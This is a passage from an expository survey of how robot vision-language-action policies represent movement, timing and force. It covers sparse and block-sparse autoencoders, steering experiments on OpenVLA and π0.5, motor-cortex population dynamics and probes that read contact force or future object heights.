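The method was much less informative for π0.5. In the action expert, removing a single feature chosen by any of the three scored rankings almost always ruined the policy, so the experiment can't show which ranking is better. Removing random features did less harm, which shows that the expert can lose some features. In the backbone, removing any single feature had little effect. Suppressing 16 random features together had no clear effect at layer 16, but at the first layer it reduced success on LIBERO-Goal,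 the suite where π0.5 depends most on its instruction, from 97.8% to 8%.

Other checks limit what the OpenVLA result means. Jin and colleagues chose features that responded to an event in one task, then suppressed them in that task and in a different one. Success fell by 17.8 points in the original task and 17.3 in the other, so the features seem to support something many tasks share, such as reaching or grasping, more than the specific event. When the researchers retrained the autoencoder from a different random start, at most two of the top five features reappeared. Swann and colleagues had found more consistent features across several random starts, but they compared patterns of activity in one episode, while Jin and colleagues compared the features' directions. A numbered feature is therefore not necessarily a fixed part of the policy, since another autoencoder may divide the same activity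 differently.

Suppressing a feature throughout a rollout also takes the policy into unfamiliar situations. One test on π0.5's action expert used only starting positions from which the policy normally succeeded. Removing a top-ranked feature for the whole rollout cut the success rate to 16.7%, while removing it only for the last 30 steps before the task would normally end cut it to 71.1%. Much of the damage therefore seems to build up over time.

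### A nearly perfect copy can ruin the policy

The share of variance that the copies explained was a poor guide to behaviour. OpenVLA's success rate fell to zero with copies that explained 99.9% of the variance at layer 16. At its last layer, copies that explained 99.5% left the success rate at 34.8%, compared with 68% normally. In the last layer of π0.5's action expert, copies that explained only 95.9% left the success rate at 97.2%, about the same as without them.

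Variance measures how much an activation differs from case to case, not how much those differences matter for the movement. For example, an activation might have two coordinates, one that identifies the task and has a variance of 1,000, and one that gives the height of the gripper and has a variance of 1. A copy that keeps only the first explains 1,000/1,001 of the variance, or 99.9%, but a policy that runs on this copy has no information about the height of its gripper.

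Something like this may have happened in OpenVLA. A classifier told successful from failed LIBERO-Spatial rollouts with 97.6% balanced accuracy when it used OpenVLA's original activations, but with only 79.4% when it used the autoencoder's features. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference between the policies mainly to their outputs. OpenVLA chooses each part of a movement from 256 bins, so a small error can change which bin it chooses, and these errors add up over a rollout. π0.5's continuous movements tolerate small errors better.

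Suppression therefore has to preserve the part of the activation that the autoencoder missed. But that part may contain the quantity an engineer is looking for, and no ranking of the autoencoder's features will reveal it.

### The bowl that rose too easily

A robot may need a feature to complete a task even if adjusting that feature isn't a useful way to control any aspect of the movement. To look for features that could serve as controls, Jin and colleagues scaled features in π0.5's action expert up and down and measured how high the robot lifted a bowl. They tried three ranked and three random features in each of two tasks. In one task, amplifying a ranked feature by 50% raised the bowl by an extra 7.2 cm on average, and the robot succeeded in all 20 attempts. In the other, amplifying a *randomly sampled* feature by the same factor raised it by 6.1 cm, and the robot succeeded in all 30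 attempts.

The random feature suggests that features with smooth, harmless effects on height aren't rare, which is useful for anyone who wants to adjust a robot's movements. But it also weakens the case for the ranking. If three random draws include a feature that changes the lift by 6 cm, finding another among three top-ranked features doesn't show that matching features to events helped. The ranked feature changed the lift by a centimetre more, but the two figures come from different tasks, so that difference isn't evidence for the ranking.

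A follow-up with new starting positions and different features found smaller effects. Amplifying one ranked feature raised a bowl by 0.9 cm. Amplifying another raised a milk carton no higher than amplifying a random feature did. Jin and colleagues accept that how to choose a feature and a strength to produce a desired change is still an open problem. Their results support the narrower claim that, in OpenVLA, features that change at events in the arm's path are more likely to be ones the policy depends on.

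### When one direction is too few

All of these autoencoders treat a feature as a single direction, but many quantities in robot policies don't fit that description. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines MolmoBot, a policy trained entirely in simulation. Its backbone represents the distance to an object along two nearly perpendicular directions, one for the approach and one for the last 15 cm. When the researchers erased the directions for long distances, a probe could still read short distances. The wrist's angle traces an open arc because the joint can't turn all the way round. The study shows what shape seven already named quantities take inside a policy, so other methods are needed to find quantities nobody has thought of.

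A screwdriver makes a good example of such a shape, because the screw sinks a little deeper with each turn. Suppose a policy represents the screw's position with three coordinates, where *t* is the number of turns so far:

(cos 2π*t*, sin 2π*t*, *t*)

As the screw turns, this point moves along a helix. The first two coordinates go round in a circle, and the third rises steadily. A linear probe for the number of turns would pick out the third coordinate and be perfectly accurate, but steering with it would fail. Half a turn should move the point from (1, 0, 0) to (−1, 0, 0.5). Adding 0.5 along the probe's direction gives (1, 0, 0.5), which is halfway between the points for no turn and one full turn. The policy would never normally produce this activation, so nobody could predict what the policy would do next.

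*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that a sparse autoencoder can represent a curved shape in two ways. It can use a small group of features that together span the whole curve. Four would be enough for the helix, even though feature strengths can't be negative in these autoencoders: three pointing 120 degrees apart in the plane of the circle, and one for the height. Or it can cover the curve with many features, each active on only a short piece. An engineer would then find a feature for each piece of a turn, and might not notice that the features belong together.

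*Block-sparse featurizers* look for the whole group at once. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) introduced them for image models, where the concepts they found typically had two to four dimensions. A featurizer replaces each direction with a *block* of several directions, and rebuilds the activation as

x̂ = **z**₁D₁ + **z**₂D₂ + …

apart from a constant. Here D₁ contains the directions of the first block, and **z**₁ is a short list of numbers that says how far to go along each of them. With blocks of three directions, the first term is

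**z**₁D₁ = *a***d**₁ + *b***d**₂ + *c***d**₃

The numbers *a*, *b* and *c* can be negative. The method keeps the blocks for which √(*a*² + *b*² + *c*²) is largest and sets the rest to zero, so the directions in a block are always on or off together. One block can represent the whole helix. After half a turn, its code is (−1, 0, 0.5), and an engineer can move to any other point on the curve by changing all three numbers.

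To understand the block, a researcher has to look at the shape that the codes trace and compare it with measurements, rather than label the three numbers separately. The block could rebuild the activation equally well using any other three directions in the same subspace, and every number would then change.

### Blocks compared with single directions

In *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models*, Swann, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) applied blocks of three directions to π0.5, MolmoBot and a related policy, MolmoAct2. They kept all tokens separate. For comparison, they trained ordinary autoencoders with 63 features active at once. The block method used 21 blocks at once, so both methods described each activation with 63 numbers.

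The main comparison used pairs of objects. For instance, a policy was instructed to pick up a banana, and the researchers edited features to make it reach for an apple. They measured how far the edit shifted the endpoint of the planned movement, relative to the shift from replacing the full activation with one recorded for the apple. Editing a target position late in the network took one block or one ordinary feature, and both worked about equally well (the block achieved 99.7% of the full effect). Editing which object the instruction named took slightly fewer blocks than features. Editing the objects' perceived positions took 16 to 20 blocks or 36 ordinary features, but the feature edits transferred better to new situations.

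Blocks look more economical here partly because the researchers count blocks rather than directions. Sixteen to twenty blocks of three contain 48 to 60 directions, which is more than 36. A block is still easier to handle if its three directions belong to one concept, but using blocks doesn't make the description of the policy's activity shorter.

Blocks did better than ordinary features when the policy ran in closed loop. In 60 trials with blocks, the policy reached for the substituted object every time and put it in the basket in 93.3% of trials. With ordinary features, these figures were 88.3% and 75.0%. The largest difference came from one pair, a towel and a computer mouse. This is the strongest result in favour of blocks, but it concerns which object to pick up, which words already describe well.

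Other blocks had more to do with movement. In MolmoAct2, the codes of one block formed an X that reflected how far the gripper was open and which side of it the image patch showed. An ordinary autoencoder had split the X into two features, one for each side. In π0.5, one block tracked the hand's position in space, although the policy receives only joint angles. It was active mainly at image positions that the policy doesn't otherwise use, where few people would have thought to look. The researchers recognised these shapes by colouring the points by measured values. They didn't test whether editing the blocks changes the movement accordingly.

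They also tried to deal with the mismatch between variance and behaviour. In one version of the method, training penalises an error in the copy mainly according to how much it would change the policy's action, so losing the gripper's height would be heavily penalised even if the height barely varied. This version didn't do consistently better in the object experiments, and it failed to find a working edit of the named object in 2 of 52 scenes, while the ordinary version always succeeded. The researchers say that blocks aren't better in every case. They also attribute part of the improvement over earlier robot autoencoders to separate tokens and more training data, which supports Ahmed and colleagues' objection to averaging.

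### Finding the lessons that taught a policy to try again

If a gripper closes on nothing, π0.5 usually opens it and tries again. In the block-sparse study, Swann and colleagues looked for the training data from which it had learned to do this. They marked 81 time steps in their own rollouts when the robot was recovering from a failed grasp, and 25 when a grasp had succeeded. One block was active at 56 of the 81 recovery steps and at none of the 25 success steps.

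The researchers then ran the whole DROID collection through the policy and marked the moments when this block was strongly active, which occurred in 4,866 of 74,604 episodes. They retrained π0.5 from its base version, keeping these episodes in the training data but not counting the policy's errors in any stretch of movement that overlapped a marked moment. This affected 1.38% of the training signal for movements.

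To test the result, they closed the gripper just before a grasp and timed how long the policy took to reopen it. The study's table shows the average rising from 3.1 to 12.9 seconds over 15 trials, though its text gives a rise from 1.9 to 14.3 seconds over five trials. Either way, the delay was much longer than with any other method of choosing which moments to ignore. The best of the other methods estimates how strongly each training example influences a behaviour, and it reached 5.7 seconds. Without a forced failure, the new policy succeeded in all 20 trials and was as fast as before.

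The abstract says that ignoring these moments is enough to remove the behaviour, but the policy still reopened its gripper, only much later. The experiment also can't show that recovery needed a block, because several ordinary features covered the same conical shape and the researchers didn't try to select data with those. Two of the methods they did compare used averaged tokens, which put those methods at a disadvantage. The experiment does show that researchers can use an internal feature to find the recordings behind a physical habit, and that they can change the habit without steering the policy while it runs.

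### Where labels come back

The search for recovery depended on people who could recognise a failed grasp and mark 81 examples of it. They needed the idea of recovery, though not the word. Swann and McGranahan's classifier depends on people in a similar way. The people who labelled its 30 training features looked for bursts of activity that coincided with something recognisable, such as a grasp or a placement, and left out any feature whose meaning was ambiguous. In the separate sample of 120 features, they couldn't match 25 to any event or visual state. Two of these were never active. The other 23 might be noise, or some might follow a quantity that no human has a concept for, and the four statistics can't distinguish between these possibilities. On their project page, Swann and colleagues say nothing guarantees that a learned direction corresponds to a single human concept.

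For OpenVLA, Jin and colleagues showed a vision-language model images from each group of waypoints and asked for a short phrase and one of six phases, such as "contact" or "detach". The scoring doesn't use these captions, so they don't affect the ranking. They could still mislead a reader, because a caption describes an event, not the feature that changes when it happens. A feature that switches on when the robot releases a bowl may track the gripper opening, the bowl touching the plate or the task ending. Jin and colleagues say the meaning of their individual features remains unclear.

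Researchers had known for years that InceptionV1, an older image model, contains neurons for curves, each of which prefers a particular orientation. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun showed the model generated images of curves at different angles and found that a single block followed the rotation continuously. Within that block, they also found components they hadn't been looking for, which repeat every half turn or faster and which earlier studies hadn't reported. These components explained why some of the known neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned by 180 degrees. The researchers call them harmonics, a mathematical term they could apply only after plotting the block's activity against the angle.

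## How do networks represent the timing and flow of a movement?

For a skilled movement, researchers need to plot activity against time as well as against an angle. Jin and colleagues' templates do this for a few steps around an event, but most of the methods described so far label one activation at a time, and a single activation may not show how fast a movement is unfolding.

Suppose a robot hand has to hold a ball for either 600 or 1,200 milliseconds before letting go. Its network could have separate units for the two waits, or it could run through one sequence of activity, at full speed for the short wait and half speed for the long one. With the shared sequence, the activation halfway through either wait would be nearly the same. No unit would represent "now", and the length of the wait would show mainly in how quickly the activity changes. Neuroscientists have argued for decades about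 whether the brain controls movement in a similar way.

### What do neurons in motor cortex stand for?

In the 1980s Apostolos Georgopoulos and others recorded single neurons in the motor cortex of monkeys as they reached for targets. Many neurons fired fastest when the arm moved in one particular direction, called the neuron's preferred direction. Moran and Schwartz (1999), in *Motor cortical representation of speed and direction during reaching*, added speed and described a neuron's firing rate with a single equation. It has roughly this form:

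rate = *b* + *a*·*s* + *k*·*s*·cos(*θ* − *θ*₀)

Here *s* is the hand's speed, *θ* is its direction and *θ*₀ is the neuron's preferred direction, while *a*, *b* and *k* are constants fitted to each neuron. A researcher can use such an equation to give a neuron a label like "up and to the left, more strongly at speed".

The physiologist Eberhard Fetz doubted that these labels describe how the brain works. In *Are movement parameters recognizably coded in the activity of single neurons?* (Fetz, 1994; first published in 1992), he pointed out that researchers typically select neurons with a recognisable relation to the task and ignore those that have a complex relation to it or don't respond. Even neurons with a measurable influence on a muscle showed diverse patterns relative to the force the muscle produced. So did the internal units of artificial networks that simulated the same kind of behaviour.

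Several critics found this too pessimistic. One noted that a label is more credible if the neuron tracks direction regardless of the force required or the arm's position. Fetz, in *Saving the baby*, agreed, but replied that few cells in motor cortex seemed to pass such tests, and that fewer passed as researchers added more situations. He also conceded that some cells track steady force very well, over a wider range than the individual motor units that produce it. His complaint about selection applies equally to people who label a network's features and leave out the ambiguous ones.

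Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012), in *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, proposed a different description:

*ṙ* = *f*(*r*) + *u*

The vector *r* lists the firing rates of all the neurons, *ṙ* is how fast these rates are changing, and *u* is external input. In this equation, the next state of the whole population depends mostly on its present state, whereas in Moran and Schwartz's, a neuron's rate depends on the properties of the movement. Here, a neuron's firing may match a direction such as "up and to the left" only incidentally.

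To look for such dynamics, the researchers averaged each neuron's activity for each kind of reach. They then reduced the population to the six directions in which its activity varied most, and fitted the rule *ẋ* = *Mx*, where *M* may contain only rotations. This method is called jPCA. In a single plane, the rule becomes

*ẋ*₁ = −*ωx*₂ and *ẋ*₂ = *ωx*₁

The state then circles the origin at *ω* radians per second, and the two coordinates rise and fall a quarter of a turn apart.

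The data came from four monkeys and included 469 neurons recorded one at a time, plus 364 recordings from implanted electrode arrays. Each data set covered 27 to 108 kinds of reach. Although the reaches weren't rhythmic, the population state rotated for about 1 to 1.5 cycles, and in the same direction even when the monkey reached in opposite directions. The activity just before the movement determined where the rotation began and how large it was. The plane with the strongest rotation accounted for 28% of the variance on average, and two or three rotational planes together accounted for 50% to 70%.

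The researchers also simulated neurons that were tuned to velocity, or to a mixture of position, velocity, acceleration and jerk. Neither these populations nor the recorded muscle activity rotated consistently. Yet the sum of two simulated rotations of fixed frequency reproduced the activity of a shoulder muscle with a correlation of at least 0.97. Rotations could therefore combine to produce a movement that doesn't itself look like a rotation.

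Fast reaches produced larger rotations in neural activity than slow reaches did, but not faster ones. The rotation speed *ω* was 8.8 radians per second for fast reaches and 9.8 for slow ones in one monkey, and 12.2 and 13.5 in another.

### Simpler causes of rotation

A rotation in such a plot doesn't prove that Churchland and colleagues' account is correct. If one neuron's activity follows a sine wave and another's a cosine wave, a graph of one against the other is a circle. More generally, neurons that always peak in the same order trace a curve. Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings*, found this kind of order in one of Churchland and colleagues' data sets, with 218 neurons and 108 kinds of reach. They divided the neurons into early, middle and late groups and plotted the groups' average activity. This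 produced similar curves, which hardly changed when they shuffled the reaches separately for each neuron.

They then simulated 218 neurons unrelated to movement. Each produced one bump of activity, a millisecond after the previous neuron, with a random height for each condition. jPCA returned noise at first, because by default it subtracts the average response across conditions, which removed most of the shared sequence. When the whole sequence started 150 milliseconds later in half of the conditions, jPCA returned circles. When all the neurons peaked together, jPCA returned no circles, even with different starting times.

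Lebedev and colleagues therefore showed that an ordinary sequence can produce circles. They didn't show that the circles in the monkey data came from differences in starting time, and Churchland and colleagues had aligned their recordings precisely to the start of the movement. The dynamics that Churchland and colleagues proposed could also produce a consistent sequence, since one neuron's activity may cause the next neuron's. Deciding between these possibilities requires changing the activity rather than only recording it.

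The rotations could also come from the outside input *u*. In *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* (2021), monkeys held an arm still until a load pushed it about 3 centimetres. While they moved it back, rotations appeared in motor cortex and in somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the body. Feedback from the arm could help produce these rotations, but it can't explain roughly the first 150 milliseconds of the rotations in Churchland and colleagues' reaching data, because the hand hadn't yet moved. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* (2024) proposes that rotations come from waves of activity spreading across the neurons.

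Rotation also isn't typical of every hand movement. *Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp* (2020) reports rotations during reaching but weak or absent ones during grasping. A pattern found in reaching therefore may not apply to how a network grips a slipping cup.

The field has since moved towards using both single-neuron tuning and population analysis. Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026), in *The geometry of cognition*, treat the two as complementary. They consider tuning to a named quantity among the most direct descriptions of neurons in many sensory areas, while population analysis helps where single neurons respond to mixtures of variables.

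### Stretching time

Many skills depend on relative rather than absolute timing. *A model of temporal scaling correctly predicts that motor timing improves* (2018) contrasts judging how long a traffic light has been red with playing the piano. A pianist can play a practised piece faster or slower without changing the order or relative timing of the notes.

In 2018 Wang and colleagues found a possible neural basis for timing in the medial frontal cortex of monkeys that had learned to produce short and long intervals. As *Temporal scaling and computing time in neural circuits* (2022) explains, many neurons had the same pattern of activity for both, compressed for short intervals and stretched for long ones, which is called temporal scaling. Wang and colleagues also built a recurrent network, which feeds its own activity back into itself at each step. A brief pulse started its sequence of activity,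 and the strength of a second, steady input set how fast the sequence ran.

The *scaling index* measures how well stretching time accounts for such activity. Researchers first express time as a share of the interval, so that halfway means 300 milliseconds in a 600-millisecond wait and 600 in a 1,200-millisecond one. Then they calculate

SI = 1 − (variation between intervals at the same share of time) / (total variation)

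Both variations are sums of squared differences from a mean. An index of 1 means that the curves coincide perfectly after stretching. Here are two invented units:

| Share of the wait that has passed | 0 | ¼ | ½ | ¾ | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A, 600 ms wait | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Unit A, 1,200 ms wait | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Unit B, 600 ms wait | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Unit B, 1,200 ms wait | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

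Unit A always peaks halfway, so its two curves coincide and its index is 1. Unit B peaks 300 milliseconds after the start, however long the wait. Its values differ at three of the five points, so the variation between intervals is 12. The total variation is 25.6, so Unit B's index is 1 − 12/25.6, or 0.53. For a whole trajectory, researchers add up the variation over all its coordinates.

Activity tied to clock time can score well above zero, as Unit B does. A unit that rose by 1 every 150 milliseconds in both waits would score 0.75, so a moderately high index isn't convincing without a comparison.

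The example also shows how testing only one interval can lead to the wrong label. From the short wait alone, both units would look like detectors for "300 milliseconds". The longer wait shows that unit A tracks progress through the interval and unit B tracks elapsed time.

### A network that learned to wait

Bi and Zhou (2020), in *Understanding the computation of time using neural network models*, trained 16 recurrent networks, each with 256 units and a different random start, to reproduce a time interval. Each network received two pulses a time *T* apart. After a delay of varying length, it received a "go" signal and had to respond *T* later. The training intervals ranged from 400 to 1,400 milliseconds, and the researchers examined those between 600 and 1,200. The networks handled time differently at each stage of the task.

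While a network was measuring the interval between two pulses, its state moved along the same path every time. The second pulse interrupted this movement early for a short interval and late for a long one, so the state's position on the path showed how much time had passed.

During the delay, the network had to remember the interval but stop timing. Its state slowed down and settled near a *line attractor*, a line of states on which activity barely changes and towards which nearby activity moves. The position along the line increased in proportion to *T*, and a single direction accounted for 90% of the variation between the end states. The activity of most units rose or fell steadily with the length of the remembered interval, so a linear probe could probably recover the interval easily at this stage.

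After the "go" signal, the network ran through similar trajectories at different speeds. In the three directions that scaled best, the scaling index was 0.98 and the average speed was inversely proportional to the length of the wait, *T*, so activity moved half as fast during a 1,200-millisecond wait as during a 600-millisecond one. The 0.98 is convincing because the index was low while the network was measuring the interval. However, these three directions contained only about 40% of the variance in the trajectories, so much of the activity didn't simply speed up or slow down to fit the wait.

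To run the same movement at different speeds, a network needs a difference in its state or its input, because identical states that receive the same input develop identically. In Wang and colleagues' network, the steady input carried the tempo. Bi and Zhou found other directions in which average activity changed in proportion to *T* during the wait. A probe on those directions could read the intended interval from a single activation, but it wouldn't explain how the network produces the interval. A researcher has to follow the state over time to see that.

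A signal that tracks time may also have little to do with timing. Bi and Zhou discuss experiments in which monkeys compared two vibrations separated by a fixed delay. The length of the delay didn't matter to the task, yet time accounted for more than 75% of the variance in neural activity. In their own networks, such signals were stronger when the delay was always the same length and the network could anticipate its end. A probe that reads elapsed time accurately might therefore be detecting anticipation or some other change that occurs over the same period.

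Temporal scaling seems to be common in brains. Hassall, Harley and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal scaling of human scalp-recorded potentials*, detected it in electrical recordings from people's scalps during four tasks. But brains can also control tempo without changing the speed of neural activity. Bi and Zhou cite a study of rhythmic tapping in which the neural state moved round a circle at constant speed, and the size of the circle changed with the tempo. A researcher who looked only for changes in speed would miss this mechanism. Bi and Zhou warn that their model of single intervals doesn't explain it.

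### Robots compared with monkeys

Some researchers have applied these analyses to networks that learned to control a body. *Dynamical Motor Control Learned with Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* (2018) reports rotations in a controller trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). The rotations had the same frequency for every target but varied in size and starting point, much as Churchland and colleagues had found in monkeys. In 2023 *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots* extended population analysis to walking, and *From Data-Fitting to Discovery* also used reinforcement learning to interpret the neural dynamics of motor control. Rotation is less surprising in walking than in a single reach because walking repeats the same movements.

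*Decoding Neural Population Dynamics through Robotic Analog* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed comparison with an animal. The team built a flexible robot arm with artificial muscles that contract when an electric current heats them. A network with 512 recurrent units learned to reach for targets in simulation, without imitating neural recordings. The physical arm then reached its targets with an average error below 5 millimetres.

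The recurrent units' activity followed separate patterns before and during a movement, and it rotated during the movement. Feedforward networks, which have no recurrent connections, rotated much less and also reached less accurately. To find out what the rotation did, Chen and colleagues isolated its strongest component and sent only that to the artificial muscles. The arm moved roughly at right angles to the target direction. They concluded that the rotation helps to correct the arm's course, and that other directions in the activity carry most of the information about the target.

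They tested this by cutting the output connections of the units that contributed most to the rotation. This increased reaching errors more than cutting connections at random did, which is better evidence than a plot, though those units may also have had other functions. To compare the robot with an animal, they used recordings of 141 neurons from a monkey and fitted a linear map from neural activity to the path of the hand. When they put only the rotational component through this map, it produced sideways oscillations around the path, as it did in the robot. But they had chosen the map to match the path as closely as possible, and they couldn't remove the component from the brain to see whether the monkey's reaches got worse.

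The robot was also far slower. Chen and colleagues plotted 10 seconds of its activity during a reach, whereas Churchland and colleagues plotted 200 milliseconds for their monkeys. The two systems may share a pattern without sharing anything about how they time a movement. jPCA also picks out the plane in which activity rotates most, so researchers who use it on both a robot and a monkey may overestimate the resemblance. Two of Fetz's critics similarly warned in 1992 that matching artificial units to neurons can involve the same selection as matching neurons to named parameters.

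### Do large robot policies keep time?

Very little work of this kind exists for large robot policies. In 2020, *Time Perception*, by Basgol, Ayhan and Ugur, repeated an earlier assessment that artificial systems made only limited use of information about time. Vision-language-action models have become far more capable since then, but in the few studies that bear on timing, researchers have studied what stage a task has reached rather than how long something should take.

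Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, trained a linear probe to predict progress in π0.5. They define progress as the time remaining divided by the length of the attempt, so the halfway point has the same value in a ten-second attempt and a twenty-second one. A single probe also worked on tasks it hadn't seen in training. They found the signal even in PaliGemma, the vision-language model behind π0.5, before any training on robot data. This suggests that much of the signal comes from the image, since a picture of a bowl halfway to a shelf shows roughly how far along the task is. Steering with the probe had no meaningful effect on the policy.

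The probe is still useful because it can raise an alarm when progress stalls. Bhardwaj and colleagues found it competitive with the best existing methods for detecting unfamiliar situations. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) also proposes linear probes as a way to monitor π0.5 while it runs that takes little compute. Such a monitor only needs activations that reflect how far the task has progressed, so it can work even if the policy has no clock.

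The clearest evidence of what such a policy does without a clock comes from MolmoBot. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* describes separate clusters of activations in MolmoBot's action expert for reaching, grasping, transporting and placing. When the researchers froze the arm mid-reach, the activations shifted towards the grasping cluster, and the share of steps on which the policy commanded a closed gripper rose by 43 percentage points. Freezing the arm while it was placing an object lowered this share by 68 points, so the policy tended to let go. Freezing it during transport changed nothing.

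The researchers' explanation is that the policy treats a still arm as a sign to open or close the gripper, because the arm usually stops at those moments in the demonstrations. MolmoBot doesn't receive its own previous actions and can't count how many steps have passed, so it has to work out the stage of the task afresh each time it plans a stretch of movement. Unlike Bi and Zhou's networks, it can't hold an interval on a line attractor from one plan to the next. It uses the arm's position and motion in place of a memory.

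Nobody appears to have published a scaling index for a large robot policy that performs the same task at different speeds. The obvious experiment would be to run an adjustable-speed policy at full and half speed and compare activations at the same stage of the task, but the camera images at that stage would be nearly the same too. The index could therefore be close to 1 even if the policy had no internal timing.

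A better place to look is inside a single plan. π0.5 and MolmoBot both produce a series of future actions at once from one set of camera images and joint readings, so every action in the plan shares the same camera input. An engineer could start from the same scene, ask for a fast and a slow version of a movement, and compare the action expert's activations for the two plans. If the activations at the tenth step of the fast plan resembled those at the twentieth step of the slow one, the expert would be stretching a single pattern. Otherwise, it would be building the slow movement in some other way, which the engineer would still have to work out.

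## Can contact and force be read from a network's activations?

Comparing a fast plan with a slow one could show how a network stretches a movement over time, but it wouldn't show how hard the fingers press. To measure that, an engineer can train a probe to predict the readings of a force sensor on the hand from the network's activations. The probe's output is in newtons and has a known error, so it can distinguish a grip of 6 newtons from one of 10, though both would be called "firm".

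*Can Visual World Models See Force?* (2026) describes a very small probe of this kind, for networks that receive only images. It applies the same weights *w* and offset *b* to the activation *zₖ* of every image patch *k* and keeps the highest result:

*û* = max over *k* of (*w* · *zₖ* + *b*)

Taking the maximum lets the probe use the patch where the contact happens without anyone marking it. The probe then multiplies *û* by the standard deviation of the training forces and adds their mean. If the mean is 4 newtons, the standard deviation is 3 and the highest patch scores 2, the reading is 10 newtons. A final softplus function leaves large values almost unchanged and turns negative ones into small positive ones.

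### From a reading to a correction

*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) uses probes to steer a policy as well as to read it. Each probe, which the paper calls an *observer*, is linear and takes the activation at one layer, averaged over all tokens. The probes were trained for OpenVLA, π0, π0-FAST and π0.5, and scored by R², the share of the variation that their predictions explain. At the best layer for each quantity, R² was 0.81 to 1.00 for the position of the robot's hand and 0.53 to 0.99 for its orientation. The movements the policies commanded were harder to read, particularly with recordings from real robots. Some of these policies receive joint readings as input, which may have made part of the information about position easy to recover, but OpenVLA had only a single camera image.

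The *controller* makes the smallest change to the activation that brings the observer's reading into a permitted range. Suppose *W* is (3, 4), the reading is 5 and it has to be at least 10. The controller adds

(10 − 5) × *W* / ‖*W*‖² = 5 × (3, 4) / 25 = (0.6, 0.8)

which raises the reading by exactly 5. If the reading is already in range, the controller adds nothing. Häon and colleagues' method, by contrast, holds its value vectors at a constant strength whatever the policy is doing. The calculation guarantees only that the observer's reading will be in range, and the robot's hand may still not follow.

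To test this, the researchers required π0.5 to lift objects either less than 10 cm or more than 20 cm while carrying them, in 100 simulated rollouts per method. The controller met these limits far more often than the unmodified policy and kept task success high. Value vectors met the upper limit about 74% of the time but never met the lower limit. Changing the instruction made no meaningful difference. But clipping the commanded movements also worked well, so engineers can limit height without looking inside the network.

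Clipping helps less when the robot has to choose how to grasp something. On a real arm, π0.5 picked up a mug of coffee by the handle in only 14% of 50 attempts, and otherwise put a finger in the coffee. Value vectors raised this to 38%, a changed instruction to 46%, and the controller to 74%. In another task, the robot had to choose a banana over a metal fork for a blender. It chose the banana 52% of the time without steering and in all 50 attempts with the controller. In a third task, the robot chose a glass bowl over a plastic one 94% of the time with value vectors, almost as often as with the controller, so steering by words can work on π0.5 even though it failed with the red and yellow chips.

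Buurmeijer and colleagues needed labelled rollouts to train their observers, and they didn't probe for force. They also left out π0.5's action expert.

### A reading that depends on the plan

A language model's unembedding already provides a direction to measure along for every token, but a robot policy has no such direction for "the height of the mug after the next eight actions". No single direction could be right for every set of actions, so Jeong and colleagues let the direction depend on the planned movement.

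A cart on a track shows how this works. The cart has mass *m*, position *x* and velocity *v*, and a robot applies a constant net force *u* to it for *H* seconds. It ends up at

*x* + *vH* + *uH*²/(2*m*)

This is the result of multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The first list, (*x*, *v*, 1/*m*), describes the cart. The second, (1, *H*, *uH*²/2), depends only on the plan. If *x* is 0.10 m, *v* is 0.05 m/s, *m* is 0.5 kg, *u* is 0.1 N and *H* is 1 s, the lists are (0.10, 0.05, 2) and (1, 1, 0.05), and the cart ends up at 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.25 m. If the robot pushes the other way, only the second list changes, to (1, 1, −0.05), and the cart ends up at 0.05 m.

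A linear probe works here only because the first list contains 1/*m*. A network that represented *m* instead would have the same information, but no fixed weights on *x*, *v* and *m* would give the right answer for carts of every mass.

The timing of a push also matters. If the robot pushes twice as hard but only during the first half second, the cart ends up at 0.30 m because it has longer to coast. The same push during the second half second takes it to 0.20 m. To capture such differences, Jeong and colleagues describe a plan by its *signature*, a list of each action's total over time, along with sums that record the order of the actions. They prove that sufficiently smooth systems have some representation from which this kind of probe can predict any finite set of quantities to any desired accuracy. The proof constructs an ideal representation but doesn't show that training would produce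 one.

They therefore tested OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that plans eight continuous actions at a time. In one simulated task, the robot puts a white mug and a yellow-and-white mug on two plates. At 404 moments, the researchers restored the simulator and tried 32 short movements, namely the policy's own and 31 variations of it. These are the R² values for the mugs' heights, in attempts the researchers hadn't used to fit the probes:

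| What the probe predicts | White mug | Yellow-and-white mug |
|---|---|---|
| Height now | 0.956 | 0.965 |
| Height after the movement, assuming no change | 0.636 | 0.620 |
| Height after the movement, from the activation alone | 0.918 | 0.921 |
| Height after the movement, from the activation and the plan | 0.946 | 0.959 |

Most of the large improvement from the second row to the last comes from the activation alone, because the activation determines what the policy would do next. Adding the plan improves the prediction further when the robot does something else. The plan helps more in predicting how far the mugs move. For their six position coordinates, R² was 0.66 to 0.91 from the activation alone and 0.90 to 0.98 with the plan. Nonlinear probes added at most about 0.03.

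### Raising the reading can lower the mug

Jeong and colleagues moved the activation along the direction that a probe uses to read a mug's current height, toward a higher reading. Both mugs ended up about 2 mm lower. They suggest, but haven't tested, that the policy may compensate for the apparent rise, much as a heater switches off when someone warms its thermostat.

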